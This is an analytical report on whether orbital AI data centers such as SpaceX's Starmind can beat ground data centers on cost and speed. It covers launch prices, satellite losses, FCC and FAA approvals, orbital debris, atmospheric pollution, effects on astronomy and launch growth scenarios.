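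**Satellite build cost.** At $3.30 per watt, a satellite without its chips costs about $94 per kilogram, perhaps five times as much per kilogram as a family car. In one scenario, Forethought's study allows about $4 per watt for the satellite's frame, thrusters, controls and assembly. A reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that this is roughly a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today. SpaceX builds thousands of satellites a year and should make them for far less than those suppliers charge, but by the reader's estimate its costs would have to be about 99% below their prices. If the satellite costs more than about $8 per watt, or just under $1 million for a 120-kilowatt satellite, orbit is more expensive than the ground even if launch is free.

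Failures of individual chips make little difference to the comparison because operators on the ground have to replace dead chips too. Losing whole satellites is much worse because working chips are lost with them. Turyshev multiplies all costs, including chips, by 1.27 to account for losing 10% of satellites a year. Even losing 2% a year would add about $1.8 billion, as much as orbit saves in the $100 scenario.

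Satellite losses seem to explain much of the disagreement between Forethought and Boston Consulting Group. If Forethought's scenario included losing 5% of satellites a year, a data center in orbit would cost 1.1 times as much as one on the ground. At 10% a year, it would cost 1.2 times as much. Elbert and colleagues get the same ratios at 5% and 10% failure rates in their most optimistic scenario. Their failure rates may not be yearly, so the match could be partly luck.

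**Lifetime.** Forethought assumes that chips become obsolete after exactly five years, just as the satellite wears out. The same reader pointed out that any other timing favors the ground. If chips are worth replacing after three years, the satellite has to be replaced with them, and a data center on the ground is about $3 billion cheaper per gigawatt over five years. If chips stay useful for eight years but satellites still come down after five, the ground is about $8 billion cheaper. Using robots to replace the chips while the panels and radiators stayed in orbit would avoid some of this disadvantage, but nobody has done this on an orbital data center.

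Lifetime also affects Forethought's claim that solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid solar with gas backup at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. That calculation spreads the cost of both systems over five years, although ground equipment lasts much longer. If the ground system lasts 20 years and interest is 10%, the launch price has to fall to about $74 per kilogram for solar power in orbit to match its cost.

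Orbit breaks even at a launch price of about $140 per kilogram against solar with gas backup, $155 against the grid and $255 against solar with batteries only. The ground figures may also be too high. Another reader argued that Forethought's estimate of $2.5 billion to $3 billion for cooling is well above the $0.7 billion in a study by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Using the lower figure could cut the ground total by up to about $2 billion, again enough to cancel orbit's savings in the $100-per-kilogram scenario.

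Most of these corrections favor data centers on the ground, so Forethought's $100 scenario is better read as close to the best case for orbit at that launch price than as the middle of the range, unless satellites turn out much lighter than 35 kilograms per kilowatt.

### Musk's claim that orbit will soon be cheapest

Musk has predicted that orbit will become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Van Berkel dates this prediction to October 2025, and Forethought, writing in May 2026, quotes a similar statement as recent, so the predicted date falls between late 2027 and the spring of 2029.

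Musk assumes satellites that supply 100 kilowatts per tonne. He reasons that launching a million tonnes of them a year would add 100 gigawatts of capacity a year, with no running or maintenance costs. Van Berkel calculates that a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, which is modest compared with the cost of building a data center on the ground.

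The usual objection is that launch is too expensive. The consultancy Bain estimates that a gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, which would cost $74 billion at the list price of $74 million each, almost three times the cost of the chips. In *Musk’s Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore’s Law Stays Slow*, Varma calculates a cost of $80 million per megawatt for a satellite that weighs 30 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with about $11 million to build a megawatt on the ground. He adds that Musk isn't betting on today's prices, so these figures don't show that Musk is wrong.

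A better test is the launch cost at which orbit breaks even with solar and gas backup on the ground, using the simplified model above:

| Mass per kW | Break-even launch cost |
|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk's claim) | about $480 per kg |
| 17 kg (Starmind, June version) | about $280 per kg |
| 35 kg (Forethought, $100 scenario) | about $140 per kg |

SpaceX pays its own launch cost, which Forethought puts at $475 per kilogram without reuse and $228 with reused boosters. If satellites really weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, Musk's claim would nearly hold without reusable rockets. At 17 kilograms per kilowatt, it would hold if only the boosters were reused.

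Those break-even costs also depend on full rockets, satellites that cost $3.30 per watt and almost no satellite failures. Starship hasn't yet flown with a full load, and nobody outside SpaceX knows what a data center satellite this large would cost.

SpaceX's stock market listing documents give a more cautious timeline, with 2028 as the earliest date for deploying the satellites. The fleet would be at most about a year old by the end of Musk's window, which is too early to know how long the satellites last. The claim could still come true in the 2030s for SpaceX's own launches, but it would take longer for customers who pay SpaceX a large margin.

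### What an earlier start is worth

An orbital data center can be worth building even if it costs more than one on the ground, as long as it is available sooner. A company with chips but no power loses money every month because the chips become outdated whether or not they run.

Chips that cost $25.6 billion per gigawatt and last five years lose about $5.1 billion of value a year. A company that would otherwise leave them idle for a year should be willing to pay up to that much extra for orbit. The next table adds the value of the head start to the cost on the ground and shows the highest launch price at which orbit still makes sense, both for these chips and for chips at $100 billion per gigawatt, the price Futurum expects Nvidia's systems to approach.

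| Head start | Chips per GW | Extra a buyer could pay per GW | Highest launch price, 35 kg per kW | Highest launch price, 17 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $25.6 billion | $0 | $140 per kg | $280 per kg |
| 1 year | $25.6 billion | $5.1 billion | $240 per kg | $500 per kg |
| 2 years | $25.6 billion | $10.2 billion | $350 per kg | $720 per kg |
| 1 year | $100 billion | $20 billion | $550 per kg | $1,140 per kg |
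| 2 years | $100 billion | $40 billion | $970 per kg | $1,990 per kg |

A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's study suggested that some buyers might pay for orbit even if launch costs more than $500 per kilogram. The table supports this if the satellites are light or the chips are expensive. Only the last case, which also assumes light satellites, makes orbit worth paying for at today's launch price of around $1,500 per kilogram.

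An AI takeoff could make a head start more valuable. If a year of computing were worth three times the $8.5 billion that Epoch says it costs, each year of delay would cost a company $17 billion in profit, even if it hadn't bought the chips yet. But failures cost more when chips are expensive. With chips at $100 billion per gigawatt, losing 10% of satellites a year would cost about $30 billion over five years, more than a one-year head start is worth.

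These premiums also assume that the company has no faster option on the ground. But a company can skip the connection queue by building its own solar and gas plant, which on Forethought's figures costs slightly less than connecting to the grid. If gas turbines are sold out, solar with batteries costs $5.7 billion more per gigawatt, so while batteries are available, a buyer should pay at most about that much extra for orbit. Orbit costs that much extra at a launch price of about $255 per kilogram for a 35-kilogram satellite and $525 for a 17-kilogram one.

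Batteries may run short too. A commenter on Forethought's study calculated that 100 gigawatts of data centers with 80 hours of storage would need 8 terawatt-hours of batteries, several years of current world production. The case for paying extra for orbit is therefore strongest if turbines and batteries both sell out while chips and rockets do not. If chips run short instead, companies can find power for all the chips they can buy, so getting power sooner does not help them.

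Elbert and colleagues forecast that orbital data centers will take 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year, even though they will probably cost more than those on the ground. They expect some customers to pay extra, such as governments that don't want sensitive data to pass through other countries. Some of the demand would also come from processing data that satellites collect.

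The largest market they identify is work that can tolerate a delay, such as generating documents in bulk, which they expect to make up 40% to 45% of the AI data center market by 2030. Such jobs could run in orbit, but customers have no reason to pay 1.5 times as much for that, because the same jobs could run at any remote site on the ground with cheap power. Their forecast therefore looks too high unless the cost of orbit falls further than they expect.

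## Licences, crowded orbits, pollution and attack

A company would pay extra for orbit mainly to get power sooner, so the case for orbit also depends on how quickly governments let it build. Permission is getting harder to get on the ground. American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers in the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News. The FCC took less than ten months to approve SpaceX's million satellites. Building in orbit does seem to avoid most of the permits for the data center itself, but the rockets still need permits.

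### Who approves what

| What needs approval | Who decides | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and their radio links | FCC | interference, debris, deadlines for launching |
| Rocket launches and returns | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | public safety, effects around the launch site |
| Radio frequencies that cross borders | national regulators, through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | interference between countries' systems |
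| Ground stations | the radio regulator and planning authorities in each country | interference, land use |

No international body assigns orbits or limits how many satellites a company can fly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each government responsible for authorizing and supervising what its companies do in space, but US law doesn't clearly assign that job to an agency for newer activities. In August 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorizing them, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited Order To Revamp Commercial Space Regs* (2025). He also told agencies to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews of launches.

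### What the FCC approved

The FCC has authority over Starmind because the satellites carry radios, though they will send data by laser, which the FCC doesn't license. SpaceX asked for radio frequencies near 19 and 29 gigahertz only as a backup for tracking and commanding satellites when the lasers fail, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026). If another operator shows that these signals cause interference, SpaceX has to stop transmitting until it fixes the problem. It also needs a separate licence before the satellites connect to any ground station.

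SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 25, 2033, then 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. The licence lapses if it misses any of these dates, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). These deadlines, at 7, 9, 12 and 14 years, match those the ITU applies to large constellations. SpaceX originally asked to be exempt from deadlines but dropped the request in October. The FCC excused it from posting a bond, which operators normally lose if they fail to launch, and from a processing round in which the agency considers competing applications together.

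The Secure World Foundation, which works on the long-term use of space, and DarkSky International objected that these waivers together removed every safeguard against an untested technology. The FCC replied that it had waived the same rules for other unproven technologies. It also set aside arguments about cooling and economics as outside its authority, so its approval is not evidence that Starmind will work.

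Courtney Reinhard, the head of the FCC's Space Bureau, signed the order on the agency's behalf without a vote by the commissioners. Opponents must ask the full commission to review it before they can go to court.

The FCC approved 67 times as many Starmind satellites as it had second-generation Starlinks. In January, the FCC (2026) authorized 7,500 more second-generation Starlinks, for a total of 15,000, and put off a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request. In July, four months before it approved Starmind, the FCC (2026) adopted new rules with clearer criteria for when an application serves the public interest. All three commissioners approved the rules.

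However, the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, and Starmind's planned orbits go up to 1,002 km. FCC rules require a satellite that ends its mission below 2,000 km to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wants the option of moving satellites that operate above 600 km into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead. The agency found that SpaceX hadn't provided enough information to show this was safe, so the company has to file a complete plan before it launches any of the million satellites to orbits above 600 km.

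Sending retired satellites into orbit around the Sun would probably take a lot of propellant. Leaving Earth's orbit from 1,000 km with a weak, steady thruster takes a velocity change of around 7 km per second. With an ion thruster that expels gas at 20 km per second, the propellant would make up about 30% of the satellite's launch mass. Lowering the same satellite into the atmosphere would take about 2%. If SpaceX doesn't bring its high satellites down, it will probably leave them in orbit around the Earth.

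### The launch limit

The FAA's limits are much tighter than the FCC's. In May 2026, Forethought counted approvals for 145 Starship launches a year, 25 from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. At 150 tonnes per launch, they could carry about 5,400 satellites a year if each weighed 4 tonnes, reportedly the heaviest that Starmind's licence allows.

If satellites last five years, the fleet would stop growing at about 27,000, because every launch would then replace old satellites. With 2-tonne satellites, it would stop at about 54,000. Either way, SpaceX would miss its 2035 deadline even if Starship carried nothing else. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that Amazon's satellite unit suggested the full deployment could take centuries. FCC chairman Brendan Carr, who was counting on the launch limits rising, dismissed this in March. Amazon was right about the launches approved so far,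 since launching a million satellites at 5,400 a year would take about 185 years.

Launch limits may well rise, because they come from environmental reviews of each launch site and the FAA wants to review less. It proposed waiving environmental requirements for commercial launches, and the public comment period closed on August 31, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). Several groups asked the FAA to drop the proposal. Scott Stern, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches*, argues that environmental laws keep companies accountable to the communities where they operate.

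The FCC is also moving away from reviewing the environmental effects of satellites. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In July, the *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) from DarkSky International and two other campaign groups asked for one study covering all the proposed constellations. The FCC had already proposed in 2025 to exclude operations in space from NEPA because they happen outside the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026). The FCC used the same reasoning when it approved Starmind and said that launches were the FAA's responsibility.

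If both agencies get their way, nobody in the US government will have to study the combined effects of launching a million satellites and burning them up. Jan Hasselman of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says the FCC has "ignored the law" (Conley, 2026, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*). Deregulation can help a project start sooner, but if a court agreed with Hasselman, it could send the approval back to the FCC, which would delay SpaceX.

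### Crowding in the dawn-dusk orbit

Almost every company that wants constant sunlight wants the same orbits, because at each altitude only one tilt keeps an orbit at a nearly constant angle to the Sun. Satellites in the same plane travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so they pass each other slowly.

Crossing traffic is much more dangerous. An operator can send its satellites north over the dawn side of the Earth and south over the dusk side, or the reverse. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would meet almost head-on over the equator, at about 15 km per second. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the Secure World Foundation lists nine companies planning orbital data centers, five of which are American and need the FCC's approval. The other four answer to other governments, so avoiding such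 crossings would depend on voluntary coordination.

These altitudes also hold a lot of debris. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit about 860 km up, leaving more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Two years later, a dead Russian satellite hit a working Iridium satellite at about 790 km. The air at those heights is so thin that fragments can stay in orbit for decades or centuries.

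The number of close approaches grows faster than the number of satellites. If satellites move independently, doubling their number quadruples the close approaches, because each satellite can meet twice as many others. *FCC Approves Musk's Plan For 1 Million Satellites* (Carpineti) reports that Hugh Lewis, an expert on space debris, predicts Starmind would have to make an avoidance maneuver every 0.03 seconds. That is 2.9 million a day, or about one every eight hours for each satellite.

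The maneuvers would use little fuel. If each one changed a satellite's speed by 1 cm per second, the total would be around 10 meters per second a year, which an ion thruster can easily supply. Dodging would be harder in a tight cluster, where a satellite can't move without its neighbors making room. If each of Google's 81 satellites had to dodge as often as Lewis predicts for Starmind, one of them would have to move every six minutes on average. Many of those maneuvers would overlap, since a piece of debris heading for the cluster threatens several satellites at once.

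SpaceX could also keep the number down by coordinating the orbits of its own satellites, whose positions it knows well. It can't coordinate with debris, or with rivals who don't share their plans. The FCC's July rules should help among the operators it licenses, because they require them to share tracking data.

### Collision cascades

In 1978, the NASA scientist Donald Kessler described how fragments from one satellite collision could hit other satellites and create more fragments. If collisions make fragments faster than the upper atmosphere removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing even if all launches stop.

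In KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Becker warns of such a cascade, which he says would also endanger weather and communications satellites. Working satellites can dodge one another, so the risk depends largely on how many fail in orbit. If 1% of a million satellites lost control each year, an invented figure, that would add 10,000 dead satellites a year, almost as many as all the Starlink satellites now in orbit. Below 600 km, most would fall within several years. At 1,000 km, they could stay up for a thousand years, so the FCC had good reason to treat the higher orbits separately.

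SpaceX told the FCC that it would release satellites at a low altitude and raise them only after checking that they work, according to Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). A satellite that arrives broken would then fall out of orbit quickly. The check wouldn't help with one that fails three years later at 900 km. Starlink has had no confirmed failures from debris, which is reassuring, but its fleet is about a ninetieth the size of Starmind's, and most of its satellites fly below 600 km.

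In response to fears of crowding, the FCC said that its rules don't limit how many satellites can share similar orbits and that it wouldn't create a limit in a single licence. Instead, SpaceX must report every six months how many close approaches its satellites had, how often they changed course and how many stopped working, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). The FCC could use these reports to act before the fleet gets very large.

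### Rocket exhaust and burning satellites

Keeping a million satellites in orbit would mean replacing 200,000 a year, if each lasts five years. At 2 to 4 tonnes each, launching them would take 7 to 15 full Starship flights every day. John Barentine of the Center for Space Environmentalism suggests there could be dozens of launches a day, and worries about the soot and water vapor they would release. Soot from a rocket is worse than soot from a chimney because much of it ends up in the stratosphere. There is no rain there to wash it out, so it stays for years and absorbs sunlight. Starship burns methane, which should make less soot than the kerosene in a Falcon 9, but the number of flights could outweigh that advantage.

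Carbon dioxide is a smaller concern. A Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane per flight, producing about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it carries 150 tonnes of satellites at 35 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch emits about 0.7 tonnes per kilowatt. A gas power plant emits around 3.5 tonnes a year to supply one kilowatt continuously, so a satellite that replaced gas power would offset its launch emissions in about ten weeks, not counting the emissions from building it.

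Old satellites may do more harm than the rockets. When one re-enters, its aluminum burns into tiny aluminum oxide particles, which drift down through the atmosphere over several years. Scientists are concerned that chemical reactions on the particles' surfaces could damage the ozone layer. In modelling led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), 10,000 tonnes of these particles a year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by up to about 1.5 °C and weakened the winds around the South Pole.

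Aluminum nearly doubles in mass when it turns into oxide. If satellites are one third aluminum and all of it burns, the oxide particles weigh about 63% as much as the satellites did.

| Satellites re-entering each year | Mass re-entering | Aluminum oxide | Compared with NOAA's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (a fleet of 100,000) | 40,000 to 80,000 t | 25,000 to 50,000 t | 2.5 to 5 times |
| 200,000 (a fleet of a million) | 400,000 to 800,000 t | 250,000 to 500,000 t | 25 to 50 times |
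| The million tonnes a year that Musk has discussed | 1,000,000 t | 630,000 t | 63 times |

Real satellites may contain less aluminum, and some of it may reach the ocean unburned. The effects also may not grow in proportion to the amount of aluminum. But even the fleet SpaceX has to launch by 2035 would probably exceed the case NOAA's team modelled, and that fleet is only about 12 gigawatts, the capacity at which orbital data centers would start to matter for AI.

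Reducing one of these harms can worsen another. SpaceX plans to steer its lower satellites toward the ocean and design them to burn up completely, which protects people on the ground but puts the most metal into the air. Leaving satellites in disposal orbits would spare the atmosphere but add to the debris. SpaceX argues that orbital data centers would reduce the environmental damage done by data centers on the ground, which use land, water and a lot of gas power. That may be true of carbon and water, but nobody can weigh those savings against any damage to the ozone layer without the kind of study that the campaign groups asked for.

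### Effects on astronomy

The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject Starmind because its satellites would be larger, brighter and more numerous than Starlink's. The society says SpaceX's changes to Starlink reduced the harm to astronomy, but calls Starmind "a fundamentally different initiative", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026).

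The dawn-dusk satellites would affect the beginning and end of the night most, because they stay above the line between day and night, which moves out of view as the night goes on. By the geometry, a satellite 1,000 km up in that orbit would be below the horizon between about 9 pm and 3 am at the latitudes of the large observatories in Chile and Hawaii. Astronomers use the hours around dusk and dawn to look for asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun.

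Heat from the satellites' radiators could interfere with infrared telescopes all night. A radiator at 60 °C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, and telescopes on the ground observe at 8 to 13 micrometers because the air is fairly transparent at those wavelengths. Starmind's satellites in 30-degree orbits would cross the tropics all night. In the Earth's shadow they would be dark to visible-light telescopes, but would still glow in infrared if they kept computing on batteries. Radio astronomers also worry about signals that leak from the electronics.

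The FCC decided that SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation was enough to protect optical astronomy. The society points out that the licence doesn't require formal coordination, so astronomers depend on SpaceX's goodwill. The FCC rejected the complaint about heat because heat has nothing to do with the radio links it licenses.

### Theft, jamming and weapons

Physical theft would be much harder in orbit. On the ground, a burglar or a corrupt employee could remove chips or connect a device to a server. Reaching a satellite takes another spacecraft, which tracking networks would probably detect as it approached. A government might still be able to do it. In 2022, a Chinese satellite docked with a dead one and towed it to another orbit.

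A thief can copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, over a network. The company that trained the model would still have copies on the ground, and its staff would still hold the keys that encrypt the copies in orbit, so a hacker who got into the company's systems would not need to go near a satellite. Orbit therefore protects the weights well against break-ins at the data center but does little against hacking or insiders.

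An attacker with few resources could also do the most damage through the ground network. Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers got into the ground systems of Viasat's KA-SAT network and wiped tens of thousands of customer modems without tampering with the satellite. Someone with the same access to an orbital data center's ground systems could switch off its chips, or fire its thrusters and cause collisions.

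Laser links are hard to jam because the attacker has to get a beam into a narrow receiver that points somewhere else. Starmind's backup radio is easier to jam, and SpaceX would need it most if the lasers failed.

The United States, Russia, China and India have all shown that they can destroy a satellite with a missile, but missiles are a poor way to stop a large fleet. A Starmind satellite would carry about $3 million of chips at Forethought's price, probably less than the missile would cost, and losing one satellite out of 100,000 would matter little. Debris from a few dozen strikes would be a bigger threat, but it would also endanger the attacker's satellites.

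A nuclear explosion in space could damage the whole fleet. In 1962, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km up, and the electrons it left trapped in the Earth's magnetic field disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Radiation on that scale could quickly use up the safety margin Google measured for its chips, and every satellite in the same band would absorb it. US officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, although the Outer Space Treaty forbids putting one in orbit.

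In an AI takeoff, governments would have more reason to attack a rival's computing. Orbital data centers would pass over the attacker's territory several times a day on predictable paths, and destroying them would kill no one directly, which might make the decision to attack easier.

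## How fast orbital capacity could grow during an AI takeoff

In an AI takeoff, extra power would be most valuable in the first year or two, before anyone had time to build much. Orbital data centers could help then only if SpaceX were already launching gigawatts of capacity a year or could start very quickly.

### What would count as a meaningful contribution

Forethought's threshold of a tenth of new capacity comes to 12 gigawatts by 2030, but data centers usually draw less power than their capacity. The IEA forecast in spring that data centers will use 465 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025, an average additional load of 53 gigawatts. A tenth of that increase is about 5 gigawatts.

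Satellites in constant sunlight can run close to full power all the time, so 5 gigawatts of them would do the work of about 12 gigawatts of typical data centers on the ground. AI data centers probably run closer to full power than typical ones, so matching 12 gigawatts of them would take more than 5 gigawatts in orbit. That makes 5 gigawatts a fairly easy target.

Five gigawatts of satellites would weigh about 205,000 tonnes at 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the mass that Forethought's slower scenario implies, and would take some 1,400 launches of 150 tonnes each. At the 10 kilograms per kilowatt that Musk claims, they would weigh 50,000 tonnes and take about 330 launches. Even that is nearly seven times the roughly 7,400 tonnes that SpaceX had put into orbit in its whole history up to March 2026, according to its stock market listing documents.

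The table shows how many gigawatts a year of launches could add if every flight carried 150 tonnes of data center satellites.

| Launches a year | What the number represents | 10 kg per kW (Musk's claim) | 17 kg per kW (Starmind, June version) | 41 kg per kW (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Starship flights in 2026 | 0.06 GW | 0.04 GW | 0.01 GW |
| 13 | one new booster every four weeks, none reused | 0.2 GW | 0.1 GW | 0.05 GW |
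| 145 | launches the FAA has approved | 2.2 GW | 1.3 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 1,095 | Forethought's slow scenario, in 2031 | 16 GW | 10 GW | 4 GW |
| 10,000 | Musk's target for 2030 | 150 GW | 88 GW | 37 GW |

These figures are optimistic. SpaceX says it designed the current Starship to carry 100 tonnes when both stages return, which would cut every figure by a third, though it expects later versions to carry twice as much. Only two of the four flights in 2026 left satellites in orbit, about 52 tonnes each time. The same mass of Starmind satellites would supply about 6 megawatts.

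If SpaceX spread the 5 gigawatts over 2028 to 2030, it would need about 460 launches a year at 41 kilograms per kilowatt, three times the FAA limit. It would need about 190 at 17 kilograms and about 110 at 10 kilograms, which is within the limit. So if Musk is right about the weight, SpaceX could reach the target without new launch permits.

But data centers would have to share Starship with Starlink. SpaceX wants 100,000 of its new Starlink satellites, according to Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026). At about 2 tonnes each, they would take more than 1,300 launches. Replacing them every five years would alone take about 270 launches a year, nearly twice the FAA limit.

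### Which steps can overlap

Before SpaceX can launch gigawatts a year, it has to reuse both stages of the rocket, build enough rockets, build satellites in bulk, and connect them to the ground. It can work on most of these at once, but not reuse, because each test flight depends on what engineers learned from the one before.

SpaceX caught its first Ship in November but hasn't reflown one, and it hasn't recovered any of its current boosters. Its four flights in 2026 were about two months apart. At that pace, a single Ship would take more than a year and a half to fly ten times, even if nothing went wrong. SpaceX can fly several Ships in parallel, but a heat shield weakness may appear only after many reentries, and SpaceX would then have to fix the whole fleet.

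Rocket production can grow while the tests continue. The number of launches the factory can support is

launches a year = stages built a year × flights each stage makes.

Boosters set the limit for now, because SpaceX builds only 13 a year, half as many as Ships.

| Flights per booster | Launches a year | Capacity at 17 kg per kW | Capacity at 41 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.1 GW | 0.05 GW |
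| 10 | 130 | 1.1 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 25 | 325 | 2.9 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 100 | 1,300 | 11 GW | 4.8 GW |

This assumes that each Ship flies at least half as many times as each booster. The FAA limit would start to restrict launches once boosters lasted about 11 flights, so SpaceX has some time to get it raised. SpaceX is preparing to launch from NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida and plans another site in Louisiana, according to Universe Today's *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*.

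Satellite production would also have to grow substantially. A gigawatt takes about 8,300 Starmind satellites of 120 kilowatts each. SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, and the same number of Starminds would supply 0.3 gigawatts. SpaceX says it will be the first company to make satellites on the scale of car manufacturing. Forethought notes that a single Tesla factory makes more than 10,000 cars a month, and making Starminds at that rate would add over 14 gigawatts a year.

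SpaceX could build that factory before the first Starmind prototype flies, but if the prototype's radiators then leaked, the company would have to change the production line or rebuild finished satellites.

SpaceX could build ground stations in parallel with the other steps. It plans to send Starmind's data through the existing Starlink network, so the first satellites won't have to wait for new stations. A 5-gigawatt fleet that served text would eventually need around 400 laser stations.

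### Forethought's slow and fast scenarios

Forethought published two growth scenarios in May 2026. Both assume that no transformative AI arrives, so neither is a forecast of growth during a takeoff.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reuse of Starship | mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Rocket factories | 3 | 4 |
| Starships built | 18 by 2031 | at least 48 by early 2028 |
| Time between flights of the same rocket | 6 days | 1 day |
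| Launches a year | 1,095 in 2031 | more than 10,000 |
| Orbital computing | about 4 GW added during 2031 | up to 100 GW working by the end of 2030 |

The slow scenario is fairly optimistic. It assumes every Starship flies once every six days all year, whereas Forethought gives nine days as the shortest time between flights for any SpaceX rocket, a record set by a Falcon 9. Each Starship would make about 61 flights in 2031, nearly twice the lifetime total SpaceX reports for its most-used Falcon 9 booster. If each Starship needed a month between flights, the same 18 Starships would make about 220 launches that year and add 0.8 gigawatts of capacity.

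Forethought calls 4 gigawatts a negligible share because it compares that single year of orbital growth with the roughly 100 gigawatts that forecasters expect companies to build on the ground over several years, by 2030. The IEA's forecast implies about 30 gigawatts of new capacity a year, and if that growth continued, the world would add about 38 gigawatts in 2031. Orbit would supply about a tenth of that year's new capacity, which is Forethought's own threshold, but only 1% to 2% of all data center capacity.

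The fast scenario requires each rocket to fly far more times than any rocket has so far. To make 10,000 launches in a year, 48 Starships would have to fly about 208 times each. If each lasted 25 flights, as in Forethought's lowest-cost scenario, SpaceX would need 400 complete rockets a year, about 30 times as many boosters as it builds now.

Some parts of that scenario are on schedule. Starship started putting Starlinks in orbit in 2026, and the Texas factory makes about one complete rocket a month, the rate the scenario assumes for each factory. The scenario's 2027 date for rapid reuse is its weakest assumption.

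Falcon's history also suggests slower growth. By Forethought's figures, Falcon launches rose from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, or 46% a year. (Forethought gives these as rockets built, but they match the number of launches.) To go from four launches in 2026 to 1,095 in 2031, Starship would have to roughly triple its launches every year. Starship could grow faster than Falcon did because it is starting from so few launches, but tripling five years in a row would be extraordinary.

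### Musk's 100 gigawatts a year

SpaceX is aiming higher than Forethought's fast scenario. Musk is targeting 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, or more than one an hour, as Wall reports. The number of launches would have to grow sevenfold every year from 2026 to reach that. Musk's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches even at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, as SpaceX told investors. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, it would take about 27,000 launches of 150 tonnes.

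The number of launches also depends on how much each rocket can carry. Van Berkel estimates about 50 Starship flights per gigawatt, assuming 200 tonnes per flight. At the 100 tonnes SpaceX gives for the current version, a gigawatt would take 100 flights, and 100 gigawatts would take the full 10,000.

Launching that often would take a lot of power on the ground. Forethought puts Starship's propellant at 4,500 tonnes a flight, about three quarters of which is liquid oxygen. Making liquid oxygen takes roughly 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so 10,000 launches a year would draw about 2 gigawatts continuously. That is small next to 100 gigawatts in orbit, but the oxygen plants would have to be near the launch sites and would need power before the satellites delivered any.

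It is also unclear who would buy so much computing. Van Berkel notes that one forecast puts data center investment in 2030 well below 100 gigawatts a year for training and inference combined. Musk's target makes sense only if demand grows far faster than forecast, as it would in a takeoff.

SpaceX has been more careful with investors, warning in an early version of its listing documents that its plans for orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX doubts the plan. The timing is more informative, because a start in 2028 at the earliest leaves at most three years to reach Musk's target.

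### How fast the ground can add power

Orbit relieves the grid only if companies can't get power faster some other way.

| Route to power | Time | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | up to 5 years in many US regions | studies, new lines and substations |
| New 100-megawatt data center on an empty site | about 2 years | construction |
| Existing building with gas turbines on site | 122 days for xAI's first cluster in Memphis | turbine backlogs |
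| Off-grid solar with batteries | no published benchmark | land, panels and batteries |

According to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the 122 days cover only the first cluster of the Colossus data center, which xAI built in the shell of an existing factory. The first cluster of Colossus II took 91 days. xAI switched on the original cluster in 2024, and the two data centers had about 1 gigawatt of computing by May 2026. So xAI, a very fast builder, added around half a gigawatt a year on the ground, about what 145 Starship launches could deliver at 41 kilograms per kilowatt.

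Many companies can build on the ground at the same time, though. The purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite grew by about 15 gigawatts in two years. On average, they added more than the 5-gigawatt target each year, even though companies were already complaining about power limits.

Gas turbines are the weakest part of this alternative, because manufacturers have backlogs of several years. Solar panels save fuel but may not reduce the number of turbines needed. The cheapest off-grid design that Forethought considers runs its turbines only a tenth of the time, but still includes a kilowatt of turbine capacity for each kilowatt of computing, to cover long stretches of bad weather. If turbines sell out, a developer has to replace them with far more batteries.

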